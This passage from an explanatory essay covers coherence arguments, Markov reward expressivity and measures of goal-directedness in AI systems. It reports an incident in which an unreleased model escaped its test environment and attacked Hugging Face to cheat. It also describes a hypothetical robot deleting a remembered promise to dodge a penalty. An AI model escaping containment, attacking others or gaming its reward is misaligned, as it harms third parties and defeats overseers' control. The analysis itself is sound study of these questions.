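Another commenter had been calling Shah's kind of construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. The name fits a function someone made up after seeing the trades, but not one that describes an agent that really does like variety. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, compares such an agent to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped money out of her, but she got the trip she wanted.

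The same goes for money. One reviewer of Shah's post suggested that coherence rules out giving someone unlimited money for nothing. Shah answered that this isn't a theorem, because he might think the other person would spend the money better, or he might simply value that person's happiness.

We can still test a particular explanation of the circular trades by changing the offer. Suppose the trader offers the agent a cent to keep its apple for the whole round. An agent with the tastes described above should refuse, since it would end up with four cents' worth instead of six. An agent that had merely failed to notice the circle might accept. Someone could invent another function on histories to fit either choice, but accepting the cent would still refute the hypothesis that the agent likes its fruit in rotation.

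### The 2026 exchange about training

Yudkowsky returned to the fruit example in a comment under Shah's post in 2026. He argued that the reply about histories misses the point because of how developers train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer lets a system act, grades the results, and adjusts the system to make well-graded actions more likely. If the grades depend on later results, circular paths waste effort and score badly. He thinks training would therefore "crush out" a preference for histories that contain circular trades. He made the same point about animals, which in daily life mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

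As evidence, Yudkowsky cited an incident from July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts that during a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat. Yudkowsky argued that a system with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to get out.

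Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had supplied a premise that was missing, according to Shah's post. This commenter divided the argument for danger into two parts. The first is to show that the agent cares about outcomes, meaning later results in the world, such as who ends up with the fruit and the money. The second is to show that a highly competent agent that cares about such results will do dangerous things. The first part is needed because an agent might want only to act at random, which would make it as harmless as the twitching robot.

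The commenter agreed that training can fill the gap, and expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about later results. The participants disagreed about whether this follows from coherence. A third participant thought "coherence arguments" had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's point about training. The commenter answered that a prediction about what AI developers will do is a different kind of claim from a theorem about preferences.

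The second commenter seems to be right about how to divide the argument, which matters more than the label. We can accept every theorem about utility and still doubt that developers will grade systems on later results, or expect them to do so without relying on any of those theorems.

The same commenter illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers playing a stock market game. They want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers and don't care how much fake money they finish with, so they leave easy profits untouched. The third participant objected that such players would soon run out of money, and that coherent traders would then dominate the market. This is a good point about markets in which at least a few people want the money. Nobody in this class does, so the pressure to be coherent would have to come from chance differences among the students, or from a teacher who grades them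 on their profits.

How much the attack on Hugging Face supports Yudkowsky depends on what we take it to show. A long series of hacking steps is much easier to explain if the steps served a common result than if the model had a separate preference for each one. But this is evidence about only one developer's model in one test, where the task suggested hacking and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticizes using the incident to support *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources. Arepo thinks this idea is too vague to have made real predictions, but someone could agree and still accept that the model was pursuing a result.

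### What a norm restricts and what training restricts

Training discourages circular trades only if the grades penalize them. Suppose an apple is worth 20 cents and the developer grades the agent on the value of what it holds at the end. Keeping the apple scores 20, and one round of three trades scores 17. If the developer adds a two-cent bonus for each completed trade, the round scores 23 and the agent should keep trading in circles. Yudkowsky was talking about training that grades later results, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that his conclusion depends on the grades, not on training alone.

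Training also can't penalize choices that a system never makes while its developer is grading it. An agent that never trades in circles would get the same grades as one that avoids doing so during training but starts when it meets a kind of fruit it has never seen. Training may well be much more likely to produce the first agent, since the second needs an extra and apparently pointless exception. But to show this, we would need to know how training generalizes to new situations.

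The axioms don't specify which differences between outcomes count. Broome's norm specifies which differences *may* rationally affect someone's preferences. If Maurice's evenings at home don't really differ in any way that matters, he is making a mistake by choosing in a circle, and he might go on making it for years. We can use facts about training, such as a developer's grades, to predict which differences are likely to affect what a system does. If a developer has graded the system on its final holdings and it still trades in circles, our prediction was wrong.

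The two can also disagree about particular distinctions. If a developer graded a robot guest only on how many apples it ate, the robot would take the last one, even though Broome could count leaving the bowl empty as a good reason not to. A developer could also reward a robot for staying at home only if it had first refused a place whose name begins with R. The robot might then reliably draw a distinction that, according to Broome, no rational traveller could draw.

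A consequentialist's ranking is supposed to order outcomes by how good they are, so we can reasonably ask whether a difference between two outcomes makes either of them better. If it doesn't, a ranking that relies on it is a gimmick, even when it gives all the right verdicts. The objection that Broome brings in substantive norms has less force against this use of his restriction, since a moral theory is already about what matters.

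Some commenters on Shah's post suggested limiting utility functions to states of the world, but Shah doubted that this would be enough unless the states were very coarse and recorded only features that humans care about. Choosing those features requires much the same judgement as Broome's norm. An engineer can make that judgement, but it won't help her predict a machine unless something in the machine's training or design made its behaviour depend on those features.

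## Tasks that no reward on states can express

Utility functions that rank one final direction above the other fit only four of the turning robot's eight policies. Limiting utility to final states can also exclude sensible behaviour. For example, a shuttle bus always drives from the airport to the university and from the university to the airport, although it could stay where it is. No utility function on its final location makes both choices strictly best, because the first requires the university to rank higher and the second requires the airport to rank higher.

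The bus goes back and forth because it carries passengers. If the state includes where the passengers are, a utility function that counts how many have arrived easily fits the bus's behavior. An engineer who first tries to describe the state by the bus's location alone, and finds that no utility function fits, learns that if the bus has a goal, it involves more than the bus's own location.

### Working backwards from the final state

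John Wentworth and David Lorell study this kind of restriction in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In their setting, the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. A policy can depend on the time as well as the state. Only the final state has value.

Once we have assigned values to the final states, we can work out the value of every earlier state by going back one step at a time:

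V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose that at a given time the agent could be in either of two positions, each of which lets it reach both A and B, and its policy is to go to A from one and to B from the other. The first move is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A, so A and B must have equal value.

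A constant utility function makes every policy optimal here too, so the question is trivial unless we exclude constant functions. Some policies are then not optimal under any remaining utility function. If an agent's conflicting choices force ties that link all the final states, only a constant function would make its policy optimal. The shuttle is an example, since it has only two final locations and they have to tie.

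Excluding uniform values is a weak restriction, though. Suppose the bus could also drive into a lake, but never does. If we assign a utility of 1 to the airport and the university and 0 to the lake, the values aren't uniform and the bus's policy is optimal. We can predict from these values that the bus will avoid the lake, but not that it will make its trips, because never leaving the airport would also be optimal. To predict the trips, we need a utility function that makes each trip strictly better than staying put.

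A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* agreed that maximizers of this restricted kind are more likely to be dangerous, but asked why we should expect a superintelligent AI to be one of them. The theorem doesn't show that such an AI would care about final states. That claim needs a separate argument, as it did in the 2026 exchange about training.

### Paying the agent at every step

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually give the agent a number at each step instead of only at the end. A *Markov reward* is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent maximizes the expected value of a total such as

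r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

Policies in this field often depend only on the current state, and for a single such policy the hypothesis is trivial. If the reward can depend on the action, we can reward the action the policy takes in each state, as Shah scored each twitch. This makes the policy optimal, and it is the only optimal policy if the agent visits every state whatever it does. Markov rewards become restrictive when a task allows several policies, or when the right action depends on the past.

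*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to communicate it, and considers three kinds of task.

- *A set of acceptable policies*: the designer doesn't mind which of them the agent follows.
- *A partial ordering of policies*: she ranks some policies above others and can leave the rest unranked.
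- *A partial ordering of trajectories*: she ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, she might want the agent to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or at least to reach a halfway point within twenty.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all the policies in the set have the same expected total reward from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

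### Treating like cases alike

Suppose a town hall uses a program to accept or refuse late applications from two villages, Easton and Weston. Applications from the two villages arrive alternately, whatever the program decides. The town hall requires only that the program treat both villages the same, so the two acceptable policies are "always accept" and "always refuse".

Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for accepting and refusing a form from Easton, and let a₂ and b₂ be the rewards for Weston.

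| Policy | Easton | Weston | Reward for each pair of forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | accept | accept | a₁ + γa₂ |
| Strict | refuse | refuse | b₁ + γb₂ |
| Favours Easton | accept | refuse | a₁ + γb₂ |
| Favours Weston | refuse | accept | b₁ + γa₂ |

Each policy's total over the whole run is its amount in the last column multiplied by a factor that is the same for every policy, so we only need to compare these amounts. The amounts for the lenient and strict policies add up to the same sum as the amounts for the two unfair policies. If the lenient and strict policies both earn the highest amount, M, the two unfair policies also earn 2M together. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and all four are optimal.

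This happens even if the forms don't alternate. If "always accept" and "always refuse" are both optimal from every state, then accepting and refusing are both optimal in every state. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so the unfair policies are optimal too. Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent has to take each action in exactly one of two states. They also mention a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must always go in the same one.

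The town hall could give the program a reward of 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing. If we ignore discounting, the lenient policy gets 2 for each pair of forms, the unfair policies get 1, and the strict policy gets 0. One reward can make the program lenient and another can make it strict, but neither expresses the demand for equal treatment. That demand is about how two decisions relate to each other, and a Markov reward scores each decision separately.

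Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, on which acceptable policies can earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks. If the town hall only wanted the program to accept forms from at least one village, a reward of 1 for accepting would put the three acceptable policies above the one that accepts no forms. But equal treatment fails this standard too, since the two fair policies can't both earn more than the two unfair ones when the two pairs have the same total reward.

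Another kind of failure involves states the agent never reaches. Suppose Weston never sends any forms, but the designer still wants the program to accept them if they come. A program that would accept them and one that would refuse them earn the same total, because neither receives the reward for a Weston form. The two turning robots, which differ only if somebody forces their first turn, have the same problem. This kind of failure seems less serious than the first, because it would disappear if we also compared policies from the states the program never reaches.

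### Finding a reward if one exists

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For any policy in a known environment, we can calculate how often the agent will take each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. To get the policy's expected total reward, we multiply each reward by its frequency and add the results. Only the rewards are unknown, so requiring one policy to earn more than another gives a linear inequality.

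The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, to find the reward that makes the gap between acceptable and unacceptable policies as large as possible. If the largest gap is positive, the algorithm returns that reward. If the gap is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

The algorithm saves time by comparing the acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state. This is enough because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever doing worse. If a reward expresses the task, we can therefore turn any acceptable policy into any other, one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable one. The town hall's task fails this test because a program that goes from lenient to strict one village at a time has to favour a village on the way.

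The algorithm's running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. However, the designer has to know which environment the agent will operate in. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

They also ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the failures aren't limited to specially constructed examples. But people don't choose tasks at random, so we can't infer how often a designer would run into the problem.

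### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, and begin with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. These guarantee a utility function on histories, which we can always turn into rewards by making the reward for each step equal to the amount by which it raises the history's utility. But calculating this reward may require a record of everything that has happened, so it isn't generally a Markov reward.

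To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth condition, *Temporal γ-Indifference*. Let t be a first step, and let A and B be two ways in which things could continue. The condition says that putting t in front of both continuations multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues state this as a condition on preferences between lotteries. For example, if γ(t) is 1, a coin toss between "t, then A" and B alone is exactly as good as a coin toss between "t, then B" and A alone. The agent goes through t with the same probability in both cases and doesn't mind which continuation t delays.

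They prove that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward r, together with the factor γ, gives its utility function:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The factor can shrink the difference in utility between two continuations but can't reverse it, and equal treatment requires a reversal. If the program has accepted a form from Easton, accepting the next form, from Weston, is better than refusing it, so accepting must have the higher utility by itself. If the program has refused the form from Easton, refusing the one from Weston is better, so refusing must have the higher utility by itself.

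Some non-moral goals also violate the fifth condition. Suppose an investor receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to add 0 or 1. She ranks policies by their average total minus a penalty proportional to the total's variance. If she always adds 1, her total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If she adds 1 only after receiving 0, her total is always 1. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but it requires her to remember what she received. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that some attitudes to risk can't be expressed with a Markov reward unless the state includes more information.

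Completeness also excludes some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't encode a goal that involves incomparable values. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, an example the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed. A designer who finds the two incomparable would have to compare them anyway to write a reward. She might do so for practical reasons, but the reward would then imply a comparison she doesn't believe.

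### A budget for the shuttle

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári discusses tasks with several rewards, where one is the objective and the others limit what the agent can do. He thinks most problems are easiest to state with more than one objective, and argues we can't generally combine them into a single reward.

Suppose the shuttle should make as many trips as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel a day on average. It can follow one of three plans.

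| Plan | Trips | Litres of fuel | Within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 14 | no |
| Slow | 8 | 10 | yes |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | yes |

The best policy is to drive fast with a probability of 5/7 each day and otherwise stay parked. On average, this uses 10 litres and makes about 8.6 trips a day, which is better than driving slowly every day. But no reward makes this policy better than all others. As with the robot that tosses coins, mixing Fast and Parked can be optimal only if both earn the same reward, and then driving fast every day is also optimal, although it exceeds the budget. For example, if the bus earns 1 for each trip and loses 6/7 for each litre, Fast and Parked both earn a total of 0.

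The budget also violates two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. Slow is better than Fast, because Fast exceeds the budget. Now suppose the bus drives only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise stays parked. If it drives fast on heads, it makes 6 trips and uses 7 litres on average. If it drives slowly, it averages 4 trips and 5 litres. Both are within the budget, so Fast is now better, which contradicts independence.

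Continuity fails because driving slowly uses the whole budget, so adding any chance of driving fast exceeds it. If exceeding the budget is worse than staying parked, no mixture of Slow and Fast is exactly as good as Parked.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. We could also conclude that their notion is too narrow, since it seems strange to say that a bus company has no goal because it has a fuel budget.

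The argument depends on applying the budget to an average. If the shuttle had to stay within 10 litres every day, and its fuel use were certain, a penalty of 5 for exceeding the limit would be enough, because Fast would then be worth 7 and Slow 8. If fuel use were uncertain, the shuttle might run a small risk of the penalty, as with Ana's ban on lying. Most duties are more like the daily limit, since few people think they may break promises as long as they keep the average low.

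In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) suspects that it is easier to train a reinforcement learning agent to follow a consequentialist theory than to guarantee that it respects rights. He thinks constrained optimization may be the most promising way to get agents to respect rights, but designers have to specify the constraints completely in advance, and agents tend to follow them only approximately.

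*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wider class of goals, including constrained problems, can't be expressed by a fixed reward on states and actions. These goals depend on how often the agent visits each state in the long run. For example, a security robot might need to divide its time equally between two rooms. A fixed reward that makes this optimal has to make the rooms equally valuable, so the robot would earn just as much by staying in one of them forever.

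Using several rewards would avoid some of these problems. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of policies that don't involve chance, there is a list of Markov rewards that captures it. In the town hall example, if we ignore discounting, one reward could be 1 for accepting a form from Easton and −1 for accepting one from Weston, and the other could be the reverse. We then require that, for each pair of forms, both totals are at least 0. The lenient and strict policies get 0 on both, while each unfair policy gets −1 on one of them.

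A program that tosses a coin for each form would also average 0 on both, although it would treat the two villages differently half the time. The result excludes such programs because it covers only deterministic policies. The result's generality is also a drawback, because we learn nothing about a task from the fact that it has such a list.

### A penalty for defecting

Some moral rules are easy to write as Markov rewards. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. They play many rounds, and the rule is not to defect against someone who cooperated in the previous round. We can treat the other player's last move as the state and give the agent a penalty of 3 whenever it breaks the rule.

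Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, using either a penalty for defecting against a cooperator or a utilitarian reward. The numbers here are only illustrative.

If the penalty is the agent's only reward, the agent can either always cooperate or copy the other player's last move, since neither policy ever incurs the penalty. The two policies differ in only one state, so this task doesn't have the problem that equal treatment has, and one reward can permit both.

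A utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to the sum each round, whatever the other player does. The agent should therefore always cooperate, even after a defection, unless cooperating makes the other player less cooperative later. The two rewards differ on whether the agent should retaliate, so an observer could tell them apart by having the other player defect and seeing what the agent does next.

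In practice, an agent will usually have another task besides following the rule. Suppose its reward is its own payoff minus the penalty. Defecting gains it 1 in any single round, so a penalty of 3 is more than enough to deter it there. If all the payoffs were four times as large, defecting would gain it 4, and it would come out ahead despite the penalty. The penalty then no longer works as a ban, because a large enough gain outweighs it, as happened with Ana's ban when each lie subtracted 100 units of welfare.

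Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that we need a separate moral reward function to judge whether an agent's behaviour is moral. On their account, an action is morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximizes the moral reward. If an agent maximizes its own payoff minus a penalty, its reward mixes morality with self-interest, so it can't serve as the moral standard.

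Knoks and Slavkovik criticize a version of *Pac-Man* for this reason. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the character to play well without eating ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for eating a scared one. They trained one policy on the game's points and another on rewards inferred from demonstrations, and a third component chose between them. The inferred rewards penalized eating ghosts but also favoured eating dots, which is just part of playing well. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the character's behaviour moral.

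Keeping the penalty as a separate function lets us check the agent's behaviour, though it may seem pedantic if the character leaves the ghosts alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, we can check whether the agent that maximizes the combined reward also incurs as little penalty as possible. It does if it always cooperates with a player who always cooperates, but not if larger payoffs lead it to defect. We couldn't detect that failure from the combined reward alone.

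But a separate moral reward function isn't necessarily a good moral standard. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss the example "Cake or Death", in which an agent can bake a cake for three people, kill them, or ask which is ethical. In one possible situation, killing them earns the highest moral reward, so it is morally right there by Knoks and Slavkovik's definitions. They find this moral theory very odd. We could also use Shah's method to write a "moral" reward after watching an agent. To avoid this, someone has to defend the moral reward on independent grounds, just as Portmore wanted independent support for a consequentialist's ranking.

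Knoks and Slavkovik have another worry about using only one reward. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend for dinner but misses the dinner to save a drowning child. The promise was still a reason to go, which helps explain why she should apologize. A single number for each action doesn't distinguish the promise from the child's life, because it records only their combined weight.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a separate reward for each value and rank the values in a fixed order, so that the agent maximizes the most important one first. Knoks and Slavkovik think this is an improvement, but they object that the right order can depend on the situation. For example, the child's life outweighs dinner, but a small benefit to the child might not outweigh a serious promise.

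### Promises and records

As the bowl of apples example showed, people also care about how a result came about, which a utility function on final states ignores. A Markov reward can depend on the action, so it can penalize a wrong such as fraud when it happens. Penalizing an act is harder when it is wrong because of an earlier event, such as a promise.

The usual solution is to add a record of the past to the state. If the state includes the town hall program's last decision, we can give the program a reward of 1 whenever it makes the same decision again. The lenient and strict policies then get the highest possible reward, and a program that favours one village gets none. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others solves the problem by extending the state in a similar way.

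But this changes what the agent has a reason to do. Suppose a robot promises a dying man that it will look after his garden. Nobody else knows about the promise, so after the man dies, the only trace of it is in the robot's memory. We could penalize the robot whenever its memory contains the promise and the garden is neglected. But if the robot can edit its memory, it can avoid the penalty by deleting the promise, which may be much easier than looking after the garden.

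The designer could also penalize deletion, but the robot might then overwrite the file or damage the disk, and she would have to anticipate each of these. She could instead keep a complete record somewhere the robot can't reach. The state would then include the whole history, and every policy would be optimal for some reward.

An engineer can make stronger predictions if she assumes that a machine cares only about the present state and that the state includes no such record. She would expect the robot to treat the garden the same way whether or not it had made the promise. If the robot does care about promises, her prediction will be wrong, even though the robot may be behaving consistently and doing exactly what the man who asked for its help wanted.

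## A mouse that usually finds the cheese

In the examples so far, a utility function either fits a policy or doesn't. That test is too strict for most animals and machines. If a mouse likes cheese but sometimes turns the wrong way, its policy isn't optimal for any utility function that favours cheese, but its liking for cheese still helps explain where it goes. We could instead measure how well the best utility function in a certain class predicts the mouse's behaviour.

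In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score for this called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves either towards it or away from it.

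### Scoring a single choice

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. To calculate its score, we start with a utility function, say 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Next, we work out how mice with this utility function would behave at different levels of competence. For each expected utility that a mouse could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it, so that we don't assume any habits beyond what the utility function explains. For a single choice, these policies have the form

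P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(b))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β determines how reliably the mouse chooses the better action. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always going to the cheese. A negative β describes a mouse that tends to avoid cheese.

Finally, we find the β that best predicts the real mouse and compare its predictions with uniform guessing, which gives each direction a probability of 1/2. To rate a prediction, we take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and average over many trips. The best β here is about 1.1, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.9. The score is then

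0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368.

The unit is the *nat*, which measures information using natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average log probability, best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.33 | 0.37 |

We can read the score as evidence against pure chance. If the mouse makes ten trips and finds the cheese on nine of them, that sequence is about 40 times as likely for a mouse with a β of 1.1 as for one that moves at random. (40 is roughly the exponential of 10 × 0.368.)

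A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten scores as high as one that finds it nine times out of ten, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could instead give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score. The choice of units for utility doesn't affect the score, because if we double all the utilities, halving β gives the same predictions.

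### Allowing every utility function

We often don't know which utility function to test, but we can try a whole class of them and keep the highest score. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try, since the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer missing it or be indifferent.

If utility can depend on the actions themselves, every policy can again be trivially described as maximizing utility. For the robot that twitches twice, the weights of 1/2 and 1/4 make any fixed policy the only optimal one. As β grows, the predicted probability of each twitch the policy makes approaches 1, so the average log probability approaches 0. The score is then 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, the highest possible for two choices between two options, and all eight policies get it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that it wouldn't be very insightful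 to calculate a language model's score with respect to the text it outputs.

A robot that tosses a coin before each twitch still scores 0. We can find the unrestricted score for any policy by using the logarithm of each action's probability as its utility. With a β of 1, the formula then reproduces the policy exactly. So without a restriction, the score only measures how far the robot's behaviour is from random, and a fixed but meaningless sequence of twitches scores as high as a brilliant plan of the same length.

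MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards something other than the actions, such as the states that result from them. We can apply their method to the turning robot by letting utility depend only on its final direction. Whatever its policy, the robot ends up facing north or south, and a utility function that favours that direction predicts its second turn perfectly. It doesn't predict the first turn, because the robot can still reach either direction after turning left or right. All eight policies therefore score 0.69 out of 1.39.

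Only four of the eight passed the earlier test, which required the robot to do its best after every history. The score, by contrast, covers only situations that the robot reaches. An engineer could improve this measure by tossing a coin to decide the robot's first turn and scoring only the second. Robots that always repeat the first turn, or always reverse it, then score 0.69, while those that make the same second turn whatever the first was score 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like this might help distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

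### Walking along a cliff

They tested the score on a simulated agent in a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff that runs between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than its move would have taken it. It gets a reward of 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The researchers calculated one score using this reward and another using the best utility function on states that a small neural network could find.

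In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy, except that some of its moves were replaced with random ones. As the proportion of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the scores for the actual reward and the fitted utility function both fell almost to 0, as they should. But with 10% random moves, the actual reward scored only 2.4, while the fitted utility function scored 26.1.

Much of this gap probably arises because the formula describes agents that make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent slipped just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. If the actual reward is used, β has to be low to account for those slips, which makes the predictions worse everywhere else. A fitted utility function can avoid this by giving the cliff a smaller penalty than the actual reward does. So the utility function that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not be the one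 it was following.

In the other experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Length of the goal region in squares | Score for the actual reward | Average score for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent was trying. The score for the fitted utility function stayed high, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the fitted function should have scored at least as well as the actual reward, if the network could represent that reward. It scored lower because training doesn't always find the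 best function, so its score is only a lower bound.

### A goal or a mechanism

Beating uniform guessing is a low standard. A toy car that turns right whenever it meets a wall is very predictable, but we don't need to give it a goal to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device, which they describe by its outputs for given inputs. The other treats it as an agent, which they describe by what it is trying to achieve. If both explanations are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

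P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right averages over many possible agents or devices, giving simpler ones more weight. In the general version of the theory, a description of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. Fernandez later suggested a similar but less precise test for the twitching robot. Under this weighting, the trivial utility function doesn't favor calling the robot an agent, because its description must include the whole list of twitches, which is already a complete description of the robot as a device.

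Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The neural network that chooses AlphaGo's moves is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description.

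They tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it. The reported probabilities give roughly these odds.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | device | over 100 million to 1 |
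| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The result for the random path doesn't mean much, because the method has to select one of the two explanations, and uniform guessing would have predicted the path slightly better than either.

On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. When the researchers assumed that an agent could have only one goal, the triangle looked like a device. When they allowed occasional changes of goal, it looked much more like an agent than a device. Whether the triangle looks like an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agents an observer considers possible before watching.

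The general version has a further problem, because a program that plans a route to a balloon is also a device, since it turns inputs into outputs. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planning program, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a device's running time as well as its length. But their comparison doesn't penalize agents for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for each bit of a goal's description. The system's behaviour doesn't determine that penalty, so someone has to choose it.

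### A mouse that always goes left

Both methods rely on an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues assume that agents are noisy maximizers, and Orseau and colleagues assume that agents usually make the best move but sometimes make random mistakes. But people make systematic mistakes, and animals presumably do too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can learn about someone's goals if we don't know how rational they are.

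They divide a policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. Many pairs fit its behaviour.

| What the mouse values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It can't smell cheese on the right, and goes left when it smells nothing |
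| Being on the left | It picks the best option |
| Nothing | It always goes left |
| 1 for doing what its policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The same numbers with minus signs | It picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

This mouse scores 0 for cheese on the measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, because it gets the cheese only half the time. If it wants cheese but has a poor nose, the score is misleading. Watching the mouse for longer won't help, because every row fits everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

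It seems natural to choose the simplest pair, and the last three rows look contrived. But these are Armstrong and Mindermann's *degenerate* pairs, and they show that such pairs are always among the simplest. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that produces something. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction:

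K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

Anyone with the policy can also write down a degenerate pair in a few more lines:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + another small constant.

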